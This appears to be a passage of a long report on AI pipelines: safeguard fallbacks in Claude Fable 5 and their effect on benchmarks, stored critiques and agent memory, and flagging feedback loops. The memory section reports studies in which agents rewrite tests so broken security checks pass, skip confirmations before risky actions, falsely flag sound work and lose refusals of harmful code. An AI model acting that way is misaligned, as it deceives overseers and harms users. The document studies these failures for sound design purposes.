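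Anthropic later narrowed some of the classifiers. In August, an update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic had also changed its policy to let Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, so the second figure does not measure accuracy alone.

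These updates also cause drift for anyone who builds on the model. A question about a lab result that went to Opus in July might have gone to Fable in late August, even though the user's pipeline and the requested model name stayed the same.

### Visible and invisible rerouting

One of Fable 5's original safeguards was invisible to users. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the passage describing it from the model's system card, the document that sets out its safety tests and restrictions. When a request concerned the development of advanced language models, Anthropic would make Fable's answer less effective instead of falling back to Opus. Its methods included changing the prompt or adjusting the model.

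The hidden safeguard could change the input x or the policy π in the loop's formula while the model's name stayed the same. Ready, who had trained a ranking model for a small travel app, pointed out that if Fable gave bad advice on such a model, a developer couldn't tell whether Fable had made an ordinary mistake, the problem had no solution, or a safeguard had weakened the answer.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or roughly one request in 3,300, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. That average understates the effect on people whose work falls in the affected class. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "anti-science", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called it "secret sabotage". Others also objected to the visible flags. Andrej Karpathy,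 who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but found its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and promised to make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement, which explains why it first chose an invisible one. According to the statement, users can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes longer to make robust. Anthropic could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false flags. Under the new policy, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. Anthropic also told Goldman that users might see more false flags while it refined the classifiers.

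The explanation is plausible, since an attacker who can see the switch learns whether a reworded request got through. But hiding the change also removes the evidence an operator needs to explain a worse answer. An operator who compared outputs over time might notice that quality had fallen for one class of requests, but would find nothing in the log to connect the fall to a flag.

Even a visible switch between models can be easy to miss. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log event, not in the answer, so people testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which model had responded.

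### What fallback did to benchmark scores

In benchmarks, some kinds of task were flagged more often than others. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, but only 2% on a test of office work, as Artificial Analysis reported separately. Anthropic's figure of under 5% counts sessions rather than tasks and averages over whatever users asked, so it can't be used to predict the rate for any one type of request.

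When a model refuses a request, an evaluator can accept the fallback model's answer or count the refusal as a failure. Vals AI, another testing company, did both. According to its *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company ran that model with Opus 4.8 as a fallback because it frequently refused biology and cybersecurity questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives the corresponding scores with refusals counted as failures. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives both sets of scores for the next version.

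| Model and benchmark | Fallback answers accepted | Fallback counted as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Vals Index (overall score) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5.1, Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (agentic coding) | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench (site reliability engineering) | 22.90% | 10.69% |

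The overall scores barely changed, but the science score fell by almost 38 points, so an operator who watched only the overall index would have missed the drop. About 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond depended on the fallback.

Fable 5.1 handled 67 of the 262 SRE Bench tasks alone, and the other 195 involved a fallback. The two scores correspond to 60 successes overall and 28 without a fallback. By this rough comparison, 16% of the assisted tasks succeeded (32 of 195), compared with 42% of the unassisted ones (28 of 67). The classifiers didn't choose tasks at random, and the flagged tasks may have been harder for any model, so this gap doesn't measure the harm done by switching models.

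*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those where safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable completed alone and 24.0% overall, so the diverted tasks don't seem to have been harder for it. That makes the switch a more likely cause of Fable's lower score, though the differences are only a few points.

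Anthropic provides the most direct comparison because Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos scored 60.9%, while Fable scored 55.8% with Opus models completing the tasks on which its safeguards intervened. Most developers can't run this comparison on their own tasks because Mythos is available only to vetted users. But they can compare Fable's results with and without fallback to Opus for each class of request, and compare both with the cost of using Opus from the start.

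## How do stored critiques affect later, different inputs?

A critic comments on one draft, written under one set of instructions. If the pipeline stores the comments, they can influence later work that the critic never reviewed. A stored comment can keep a mistake from recurring or cause a new one, depending on how much of the original context it preserves and how the next model applies it.

### How one critique becomes a general suspicion

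The grader's objection to EVgo's press release can illustrate how a critique changes in storage. The published run didn't store the objection, so the second and third wordings in this table are invented.

| Stage | Wording | Lost information |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | EVgo's net loss cites a press release, but the rubric requires the annual or quarterly filing. | None |
| Stored note | This claim lacked a primary source. Cite filings for financial figures. | The rubric, and the fact that EVgo publishes filings |
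| After merging with similar notes | Distrust company figures that lack a primary source. | The difference between a badly sourced figure and a wrong one |

A month later, a customer orders a report on a private battery maker, which files no public accounts. The pipeline searches its stored notes for ones similar to the request and retrieves this one because both concern company finances. The generator may then leave out a sound revenue figure that comes from the company's own press release. If the generator includes the figure, a critic that reads the note may flag it even though the cited page supports it.

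A note about EVgo alone would be useless for other reports, so it makes sense for the model to generalise when it writes one. In the memory system that Gallego tested, the prompt includes instructions to generalise, "not focusing on concrete examples", and to give files general names. Before a new task, the model lists the file names and opens the files that look relevant. A broad name makes a lesson easier to find again, but it also makes the model more likely to open the file for a task the lesson doesn't fit.

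### Overgeneralising in writing and in reading

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, distinguish two points at which a lesson can become too broad. A model can write a note that covers more situations than the original session justified, or it can apply a note to situations outside the note's wording. Let H be the original session and m the memory of it. The scope of the session, sc(H), is the set of situations in which the lesson is justified, and sc(m) is the set that the memory covers as worded. The model has overgeneralised in writing if:

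sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅

This means sc(m) contains some situations that are not in sc(H). The model overgeneralises in reading when it acts on the memory in a situation outside both sets.

The note's wording, "company figures", covers the battery maker, but the critique was justified only for situations that don't include it, so the error occurred when the note was written. If the note had kept the words "for listed companies" and the generator had still applied it to the battery maker, the error would have occurred when the generator read the note. Better wording can prevent only errors made in writing the note. A raw transcript keeps the session's full context, so any overgeneralisation from it occurs when the generator reads it.

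Liang and colleagues tested five Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model took part in scripted sessions in which nobody requested or rewarded bad behaviour, and wrote notes about them. The researchers then loaded a note into a fresh session with a task outside the lesson's scope, and compared the result with the same task without memory. They tested for four harms:

| Harm | Original session | Later task | Without memory | With a note |
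|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | A user tells the agent to stop asking for confirmation during a clean-up | High-stakes actions that need a check first | Under 1% unsafe (Sonnet 4.6) | 66–81% |
| Sycophancy | A user asks for kindness after a painful event | Choosing between the user's poem and a better one | 21% chose the user's (Sonnet 4.6) | 55% |
| Over-critique | A user complains that lax feedback hid errors | Reviewing sound arguments | About 1% wrongly flagged (Opus 4.7) | 60% |
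| Cheating | The agent correctly updates outdated software tests | Coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification | 29% cheated (Opus 4.8) | 74% |

Some models were less susceptible to some of these effects. With notes, Claude Fable 5 acted without asking the user in only about 5% of the runs where it should have asked, and its cheating rate rose by only one percentage point, to 19%. But it was no less prone to over-critique, wrongly flagging 54% of sound arguments.

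An operator can't rely on checking a note's wording to prevent unsafe actions. A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction, so most contained a writing error. But notes with fairly narrow wording led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest notes. On tasks where the agent should have consulted the user, raw transcripts raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions to about a third, and notes raised it to about 80%. Reading errors alone therefore did considerable harm, and converting the session into a note made it worse.

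### When a request for rigour produces false flags

In the over-critique experiment, the original session began with a user describing a setback that lax feedback caused, such as a failed exam or a report that someone approved without checking. The user was frustrated at being reassured instead of corrected. Liang and colleagues wrote ten such messages, and each Claude model wrote ten notes in response. About 92% of the notes contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work. One by Opus 4.7 included the instruction "Rigor over reassurance."

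In a fresh session, the model then reviewed 40 sound arguments, which the prompt presented as the user's own. The researchers had written these on topics from a set of faulty arguments, using valid reasoning and keeping the length similar. As a check, they had Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 judge each argument five times, and by majority verdict both models found all 40 sound. With the same prompt, the two models flagged 37 and 36 of 40 faulty arguments, so they weren't just approving everything. The researchers counted a review as a false flag only if it asserted a flaw, not if it merely expressed doubt.

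Without memory, no model wrongly flagged more than 4% of the arguments. With the notes, the rate was 64.5% for Sonnet 5, 60.5% for Opus 4.7, 53.9% for Fable 5 and 45.8% for Opus 4.8. One argument proposed a business strategy that served existing and new customers at once. Without memory, Opus 4.7 praised it for rejecting a false choice between the two groups. With a note, it called the same move a straw man, because nobody had proposed such a choice. The model asserted a flaw in this argument with each of the ten notes, but in none of the ten runs without memory.

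A model judge scored those reviews, but two other tests needed no judge. In one, Opus 4.7 had to choose between two poems, the stronger of which was the user's. It chose the user's poem 55% of the time without memory and 24% with the notes. In the other, all five Claude models gave strong math olympiad proofs lower grades with the notes. The largest average drop was only 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 3, so the notes had much less effect where the standard was more definite. GPT-5.6 shifted slightly in the same direction on all three tests.

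A change of this size would make a critic's flags almost useless. In the earlier example, 80 of 1,000 claims were unsupported. If the critic now catches all 80 but also flags 4% of the 920 sound claims, about 68% of its flags are right. If it flags 60% of the sound claims instead, it produces 552 false flags, and only about 13% of its flags are right.

The user did ask for stricter feedback, and some added strictness might be welcome if it caught more real errors. Liang and colleagues report the effect of these notes only on sound work, so their results can't show whether it did. They also don't compare the notes with an unrelated note, but the kindness notes moved judgements in the user's favour, so the mere presence of a note is unlikely to have caused the false flags. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke this failure, so the rates don't predict how often it happens in ordinary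 use.

Liang and colleagues suggest remedies for over-critique but didn't test them. They propose training models to record when and why a user gave an instruction, storing that scope with each memory, and training models to treat remembered preferences as evidence instead of orders when the stakes are high.

### How stored feedback can make a pipeline laxer

A stored lesson can also make a model ignore correct flags. In Liang and colleagues' coding experiments, the agent first worked through ten sessions in which an outdated test wrongly flagged a correct program, and the agent was right to update the test. It then met 50 cases in which the test correctly flagged a broken security or data safeguard. In one, a permission check gave administrator rights to unknown users.

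In 82% of runs with its own notes from the earlier sessions, Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault, compared with 3% of runs without memory. In the permission case, the altered tests usually required that unknown users be able to delete data, so repairing the program later would have made the tests fail. When given raw transcripts of the same ten sessions instead, Sonnet 5 hid the fault in only 1% of runs. The notes included the procedure, "update the test", but often left out why it had been correct.

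Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that lessons from ordinary work can weaken an agent's refusals. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised strategies from three rounds of software tasks. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% and produced harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%.

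Shao and colleagues also tested memories that contained customers' reactions to past actions. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which an action that had earned good feedback before was wrong for the new request. Seven models took a harmful action in an average of 71.8% of cases, and never did without the memories. In one case, a medical agent reassured a gunshot victim and advised them to breathe deeply, because that had satisfied earlier patients.

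The change can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent behaved steadily until about round 60 and then became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. This was one simulation with ten test questions at each checkpoint, but it suggests that one misleading rating can change how an agent treats a whole class of requests.

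### What repeated rewriting removes

Even accurate stored feedback can lose its value if a model keeps rewriting it. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, called context collapse. A model working through AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps, rewrote all its stored advice after each task. At step 60, the advice was 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the advice to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the model achieved with no stored advice.

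Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that rewriting stored lessons can also cause a more gradual decline in performance. They tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles it had already solved without memory. The model updated its lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solution available every time. After ten rounds, it could solve only a little over half of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the solutions themselves didn't cause the decline.

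Ten repeated runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles gave a similar result. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten. The researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve without memory, which somewhat inflates the first figure but can't explain the drop from 55.1% to 38.5%.

To find which part of the process did the damage, Zhang, Lin and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could see or change when it updated its memory:

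| Method of updating the store | Accuracy on the puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add new lessons while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but never edit them | 64.0% |
| Add new lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw attempts and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Editing old lessons was harmful, and so was reading them while writing new ones, because an early mistake could influence every later lesson. But even the best method of writing lessons did worse than keeping the raw attempts, because the model lost some information the first time it summarised the attempts.

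The faulty lessons had three main causes. The model combined experiences from different types of task, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and fitted lessons too closely to a run of similar examples. In a simulated online shop, a single stored procedure led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now", and deleting that procedure raised the success rate.

More capable agents also had this problem. In a test where agents could inspect, revise and delete their own memories, GPT-5.5's score rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, a net gain. Some decline from a peak is likely in any noisy series because the peak is partly luck, but that can't explain why GPT-5.5 finished ten points below where it started.

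### Storing lessons as separate entries

Zhang, Hu and colleagues designed their system, ACE, to prevent context collapse. Its Generator attempts a task, its Reflector draws lessons from the attempt, and its Curator turns those lessons into short entries for a shared playbook. Each entry has an identifier and two counters, which record how often the Generator marked it as helpful or harmful. An ordinary program, not a model, adds the entries to the playbook and removes near-duplicates, so one bad update can't erase everything else.

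With DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles, ACE raised the average score on AppWorld from 42.4% to 59.5%. It learned as it worked, using only feedback from running its code and not the correct answers. Dynamic Cheatsheet, the method whose context had collapsed, reached 51.9% under the same conditions.

The gains were less reliable when the feedback was weaker. On a task of labelling terms in financial documents, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% when the Reflector had the correct answers, but lowered it to 67.3% without them. On a second financial test, which required calculations, ACE improved the score in both conditions. This matters for a research pipeline because its critic rarely has a reference answer and can't run a report to see whether it works.

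ACE still improved performance when its lessons were occasionally bad. Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the Reflector at fixed intervals with one instructed to write harmful advice. In the version of the labelling task with correct answers, ACE scored 78.3% with no harmful advice, 76.1% with harmful advice at every fifth step, and 66.7% with harmful advice at every step. Only the last score was below the 70.7% achieved without ACE.

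Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tested ACE. On AppWorld, it had the best score of any method for Qwen3.5-27B (76%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (74%), but GPT-5 Mini did slightly worse with it than with no memory. Separate entries are a sensible protection against collapse, but they don't guarantee that a model writes good lessons.

### Errors that the critic lets into memory

Some pipelines store whole answers as examples instead of storing lessons. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's new answer tends to resemble the stored answer. They call this "experience-following". It helps when the stored answer is right, but a wrong answer can lead to another wrong answer, which the agent may then store.

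The critic's judgement therefore determines what later tasks imitate. Xiong and colleagues compared four policies, all starting with the same examples, on agents that answer questions about hospital records, plan a car's path and identify network attacks, mostly using GPT-4o mini. The last policy used comparison with the correct answer in place of careful human review.

| What the agent stores | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
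|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every answer | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers that a model critic accepts | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Answers that pass the strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything never helped. Storing only what the model critic accepted nearly doubled accuracy on hospital records but made the driving agent perform worse than storing nothing new. In a loop with memory, wrongly accepting a faulty output can therefore do damage beyond that output, because later outputs may copy the fault.

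Deleting bad examples can limit the spread, but it depends on the same judgement of results. Xiong and colleagues deleted examples that had repeatedly preceded poor results. Accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7% with the strict check but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% with the model critic, partly because the critic misjudged results and removed useful examples. An operator with an unreliable critic might do better to delete examples that the agent rarely retrieves. That policy greatly reduced the size of the memory and usually lowered accuracy by less than two points.

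### Lessons from a different kind of task

The studies so far suggest keeping details, but *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that general lessons worked better. It gave coding agents memories only from benchmarks other than the one being tested. With GPT-5 Mini, the average success rate over six benchmarks was 52.3% without memory, 53.4% with raw records of earlier work and 56.0% with short general insights. The benefit came mainly from working habits, such as inspecting the requirements first and testing a change before submitting it, while specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the gains.

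This doesn't necessarily contradict the puzzle experiments. The raw attempts in those experiments came from the same family of tasks, so their details were likely to be useful again, while the details here came from other kinds of task and could mislead the agent. In one case, an agent copied stored commands that didn't suit its environment, and failed. The model also wrote each insight only once, which avoided the damage from repeated editing.

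Stored lessons still caused some tasks to fail that the agent could solve without them. Kim, Kang and colleagues identified three causes of this negative transfer:

- **Misleading resemblance.** The agent retrieves a memory that looks similar but concerns a different problem, and builds on its assumptions. A note about a listed carmaker's accounts could mislead a report on a private one in this way.
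- **False confidence from checking.** The agent follows a remembered checking routine, passes its own superficial test and overlooks the actual requirements. A research agent might confirm that every link opens and never ask whether the pages support the claims.
- **Misapplied good practice.** The agent follows a procedure that worked before, even though it conflicts with the new task. Insisting on annual filings for a firm that has none is an example.

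More elaborate retrieval did no better than choosing memories by simple text similarity, which gave an average success rate of 63.0% on three of the benchmarks. The rate was 59.8% when a model picked the three most useful of 20 candidates, and 60.8% when a model rewrote the memories to suit the task. Differences this small could be due to chance, but they give no reason to expect that a model can reliably tell in advance which lessons will apply.

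### What separates helpful from harmful storage

The clearest gains came when later tasks were judged by the same standard as the task that produced the feedback. Gallego's writing tasks fell into five categories, each with a shared rubric, so a lesson from one text was likely to suit the next in its category. After two rounds of feedback, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro matched or exceeded the scores they got by critiquing and rewriting every text. For Sonnet 4.5, the only model with reported costs, using the memory was also much cheaper than repeated rewriting. A research pipeline gets the same advantage if a customer's sourcing rules stay the same, but not if it applies them to customers with different rules.

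The kind of instruction in a lesson also seems to matter. "Open the source and find the figure" adds a check, and in most reports the worst result is some wasted time. "Don't ask for confirmation" removes a check, and "distrust company figures" replaces one with a fixed judgment. The most harmful notes in *The Memory Trap* were of the last two kinds, while many of the useful insights in the coding study added an inspection or a test. No experiment has compared these kinds directly, and the agents that trusted their own superficial tests show that even a note about checking can do harm.

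Telling agents how to use memory helps only partly. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and decide independently. The coding agent then refused 66.9% of harmful requests, up from 54.4% but still far below the original 99.4%. In the cases with customer feedback, harmful actions fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

A more thorough approach is to store the conditions for using a lesson and revise them separately from the lesson. Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, built a system for teams of agents in which each rule has a list of situations where it applies and a list of situations where the agent should avoid it. When a rule appears to have caused harm, the system first checks whether the rule was wrong for the situation. If so, it adds an exception and leaves the rule unchanged. It edits the rule only if there is evidence that the rule itself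 is defective, and then tests the edit on earlier tasks.

Hao and colleagues tested the system with a small model, Qwen3-4B, in three multi-agent frameworks. The system's average scores were 0.5 to 4.3 points higher than the best alternative's. The largest reported gain was in planning, where the score in one framework rose from 28.5 to 37.7. Results on factual questions were mixed.

For the EVgo critique, such a note might advise citing a listed US company's annual or quarterly filing for its results when the customer's rubric requires it. The note would exempt private firms and link to the original critique so that a later model or person could check why the rule exists. Models apply even narrowly worded notes too widely, so the operator would still have to test the note on reports it shouldn't affect, such as one on a private battery maker. The operator could also apply the note to a random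 half of requests to measure its effect.

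## Can flags on one class of inputs produce more flags on that class?

Flags on one class of inputs can lead to more flags on that class if they affect where the pipeline looks for faults, how strictly it judges, or which model processes the inputs. Researchers have proved this in mathematical models and observed parts of the process in other automated systems. In language-model pipelines, they have measured single steps of the process, but not a class whose flags keep increasing.

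Suppose a research pipeline can carefully check 100 claims a day. It divides these checks between finance and medical reports in proportion to the faults already recorded for each class. In both classes 10% of claims are faulty, but by chance the record starts with 12 faults in finance and 8 in medicine.

| | Finance | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Faults on record at the start | 12 | 8 |
| Checks per day | 60 | 40 |
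| Faults found per day | about 6 | about 4 |
| Faults on record after ten days | 72 | 48 |
| Faults found per check | 10% | 10% |

Both classes have the same rate of faults per check, since 6/60 and 4/40 are both 10%. Every recorded fault is real, but the gap between the classes' fault counts grows from 4 to 24, so the case against finance seems to get stronger.

### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed this problem in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), for software that uses crime records to choose where police patrol. Their model is an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. The software draws a ball, sends an officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of that colour. They assume that the record holds only counts, that officers find crime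 at its true rate, and that no information comes from a neighbourhood without a patrol.

If the two crime rates are equal, each neighbourhood's share of patrols settles at a random value that depends only on the starting counts, n_A and n_B:

long-run share of A ~ Beta(n_A, n_B)

With 12 and 8 balls, this beta distribution averages 60%, and the class with the early lead has an 82% chance of permanently getting more than half of the checks. More data can't correct this, because the software never compares its number of finds with its number of visits.

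If the rates differ at all, even if they are 10% and 11%, the neighbourhood with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol. The theorem does not give the time this takes. On the model's average path, two classes with these rates and ten recorded faults each would reach a 60:40 split after about 13,000 checks. A 90:10 split would take about 350 billion recorded faults, so a difference this small may never cause a complete runaway in practice. With rates of 10% and 20%, a 90:10 split would take about 4,800 checks, which is less than two months at 100 checks a day.

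Ensign and colleagues also simulated patrols with drug-crime data from Oakland, using a version of the urn that gradually forgets old records. Allocating patrols by true crime rates would have sent 56.7% of them to the first of two districts, but the model came to send all of them there. Reports from residents, which arrive whether or not police are present, reduced the error but did not remove it. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which used data from Baltimore, found that bias grew in most scenarios but sometimes reversed when the pattern of crime changed.

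Ensign and colleagues correct the record by discarding some of the finds. If a neighbourhood gets 60% of the patrols, each crime officers discover there has a 60% chance of being discarded. In the two-class example, this leaves an average of 2.4 of the six finance faults and 2.4 of the four medical ones. An operator can also divide each class's finds by its share of the checks, which gives 6/0.6 = 10 and 4/0.4 = 10. In the simulations, the corrected shares settled near the true ones.

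The correction works only if checks find faults at their true rate. A critic that wrongly flags some classes more often than others doesn't meet that condition. In the earlier example of two equally faulty classes, the critic flagged nearly twice as many claims in one as in the other. Dividing flags by checks would preserve this gap, so the record should count only faults that a more reliable check has confirmed.

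### Cases that nobody checks

In many pipelines, a person reviews the flagged claims and the rest go straight to the customer. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes the general problem of selective labels, in which past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. A bank, for instance, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) defines a stricter version, in which the learner sees the true label only for cases it predicted to be positive. In a pipeline that reviews only flagged claims, the operator likewise learns which of the critic's flags were false but not which passed claims were faulty.

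Such feedback can raise or lower the number of flags. A pipeline that counts confirmed faults directs more checks to classes where it has already found them. If a pipeline instead learns from its visible mistakes, most of those are false flags, which it can reduce by making the critic less strict.

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) simulated the second case in credit screening, using fixed rules in place of language models. Analysts reviewed every flag but audited only 5% of cleared cases. After a change in regulation made the screen flag too much, an automatic process proposed new settings and adopted any that produced fewer visible errors. In 49 of 90 runs, the final screen missed more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. In one group of runs it missed 80% on average, while its false-flag rate was as low as the correct rule's.

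The audit revealed some of these misses, but the process gave them too little weight. Suppose a change removes 100 false flags and causes 200 false acceptances. A 5% audit finds about ten of the 200, so visible errors fall by 90. If the operator counts each error found in the audit 20 times, the total rises by 100 instead. Akhtyamov tested a different safeguard, trying each change on fully labelled past cases before adopting it. That process adopted 144 of 7,449 proposals, and none of the 144 increased errors on a separate set of past cases. The safeguard needs labels that follow the new regulation, because with the old labels it rejected every proposal, including the correct one.

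Random checks of passed cases have long been used to address one-sided feedback. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) traces the idea to the "apple tasting" problem, for which Helmbold and colleagues proposed randomly changing some negative predictions to positive to obtain their labels. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) states the underlying requirement as an overlap condition, which requires almost every kind of case to have some chance of getting a label. If a pipeline never checks passed medical claims, reweighting its other records can't show how many of those claims are faulty.

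### When flags change the work itself

In the urn model, patrols affect what the police record but not how much crime there is. A flag in a pipeline can also make the work worse. If flags on finance reports cause a fallback to a weaker model, that model may make more mistakes and get more flags. The class would then have a higher fault rate, and dividing faults by checks would measure it correctly.

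Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied predictions that influence the outcome they are meant to predict. A bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, for example, which makes default more likely. If the bank keeps retraining its model on the results, each version learns from data that the previous one helped to create:

θ_(t+1) = the θ that minimises E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z ~ D(θ_t)

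Here θ_t stands for the current model's parameters, D(θ_t) is the distribution of data while that model is in use, and ℓ is the error that training tries to reduce. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if:

εβ / γ < 1

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes. The constant β limits how quickly the slope of the error function changes, and γ is the minimum curvature of that function. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction, so the model alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

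A stable model isn't necessarily the best one. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Retraining settles on a forecast of μ/(1 − ε), where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the forecast influences it, but the forecast with the lowest average error is μ/(1 − 2ε). A critic could likewise stop changing between rounds and still be a poor critic. The convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that a language model will stop changing, because its training doesn't meet the theorem's conditions on the error function.

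*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to a language-model router that learns from the responses it chooses to sample. Estimation errors in one round affect the data for the next, so ordinary confidence intervals can be much too narrow. If the same class looks bad in five successive rounds, an operator therefore doesn't have five independent pieces of evidence.

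### A simple model of loop gain

The strength of a loop can be illustrated with one equation. Let r_t be the share of a class that the critic flags in round t:

r_(t+1) = a + b · r_t

The base rate a is the share of inputs the critic would flag if past flags had no influence. The loop gain b is the number of extra flags that each flag causes in the next round. If b is below 1, the flag rate settles at a/(1 − b), which has the same form as the result for the coin.

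| Loop gain b | Long-run flag rate when a = 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 50% |
| 1 | Rises 5 points a round until the critic flags everything |

This is an illustration and is not fitted to any pipeline. In practice, b would change as the flag rate rose and would differ between classes.

Stored warnings are one source of b. Suppose every flag leaves a note that raises the chance of another flag by 5 percentage points each time the critic reads it. If the critic reads each note ten times in the next round, b is 0.5. If it reads each note 18 times, b is 0.9, and the long-run flag rate is five times as high as when b is 0.5.

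Adaptive thresholds are a second source of additional flags, if flags on a class make the critic stricter with it. They can also make the critic less strict. *SafeGPT* (2026), a design for company chatbots, uses false flags to refine the thresholds and missed violations to expand what the system checks for. The third source is retraining, when the critic learns from its own flags as if they were correct labels.

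A high gain can be hard to notice because the rate climbs gradually. With b = 0.9, the rate rises from 5% to 9.5% in one round and reaches only 34% after ten. Small reductions in gain matter most when the gain is high. Lowering b from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the long-run rate from 50% to 25%.

### Evidence from content moderation

Pinterest uses a vision-language model to decide which borderline posts need human review. In *PinSieve*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that people review flagged posts by default, while passed posts get labels mainly through audits. The new model raised the share of posts that pass automatically from 20.48% to 41.99%, so a larger share of posts now depends on audits for labels.

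In an offline test, the researchers retrained the model on past cases chosen in different ways, then measured the share of bad posts that would pass if the model passed the lower-scoring half of all posts. The share was 16% after retraining on a random selection and 72% after retraining on the model's own known errors, which came disproportionately from cases that people had reviewed. This is one test on one month of data, but it shows how badly a model can perform after retraining on selectively labelled mistakes.

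*Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) describes a feedback loop involving Perspective, Google's tool for scoring toxic language, which flags too much African-American English and LGBTQIA+ content. Developers have used the tool to remove text from training data and then to grade the resulting models. A model that shares the tool's bias therefore scores well, and the errors stay hidden. This is evidence that circular evaluation affects particular classes of text, but not that the flag rate rose from round to round.

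### Tests with language models

A critic's past verdict can influence its next one even when the past verdict contains no useful information. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. When the prompt included an attempt number and a randomly chosen low previous score, seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average. The share of texts that Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted fell by 22 percentage points, and GPT-4.1's fell by 14.

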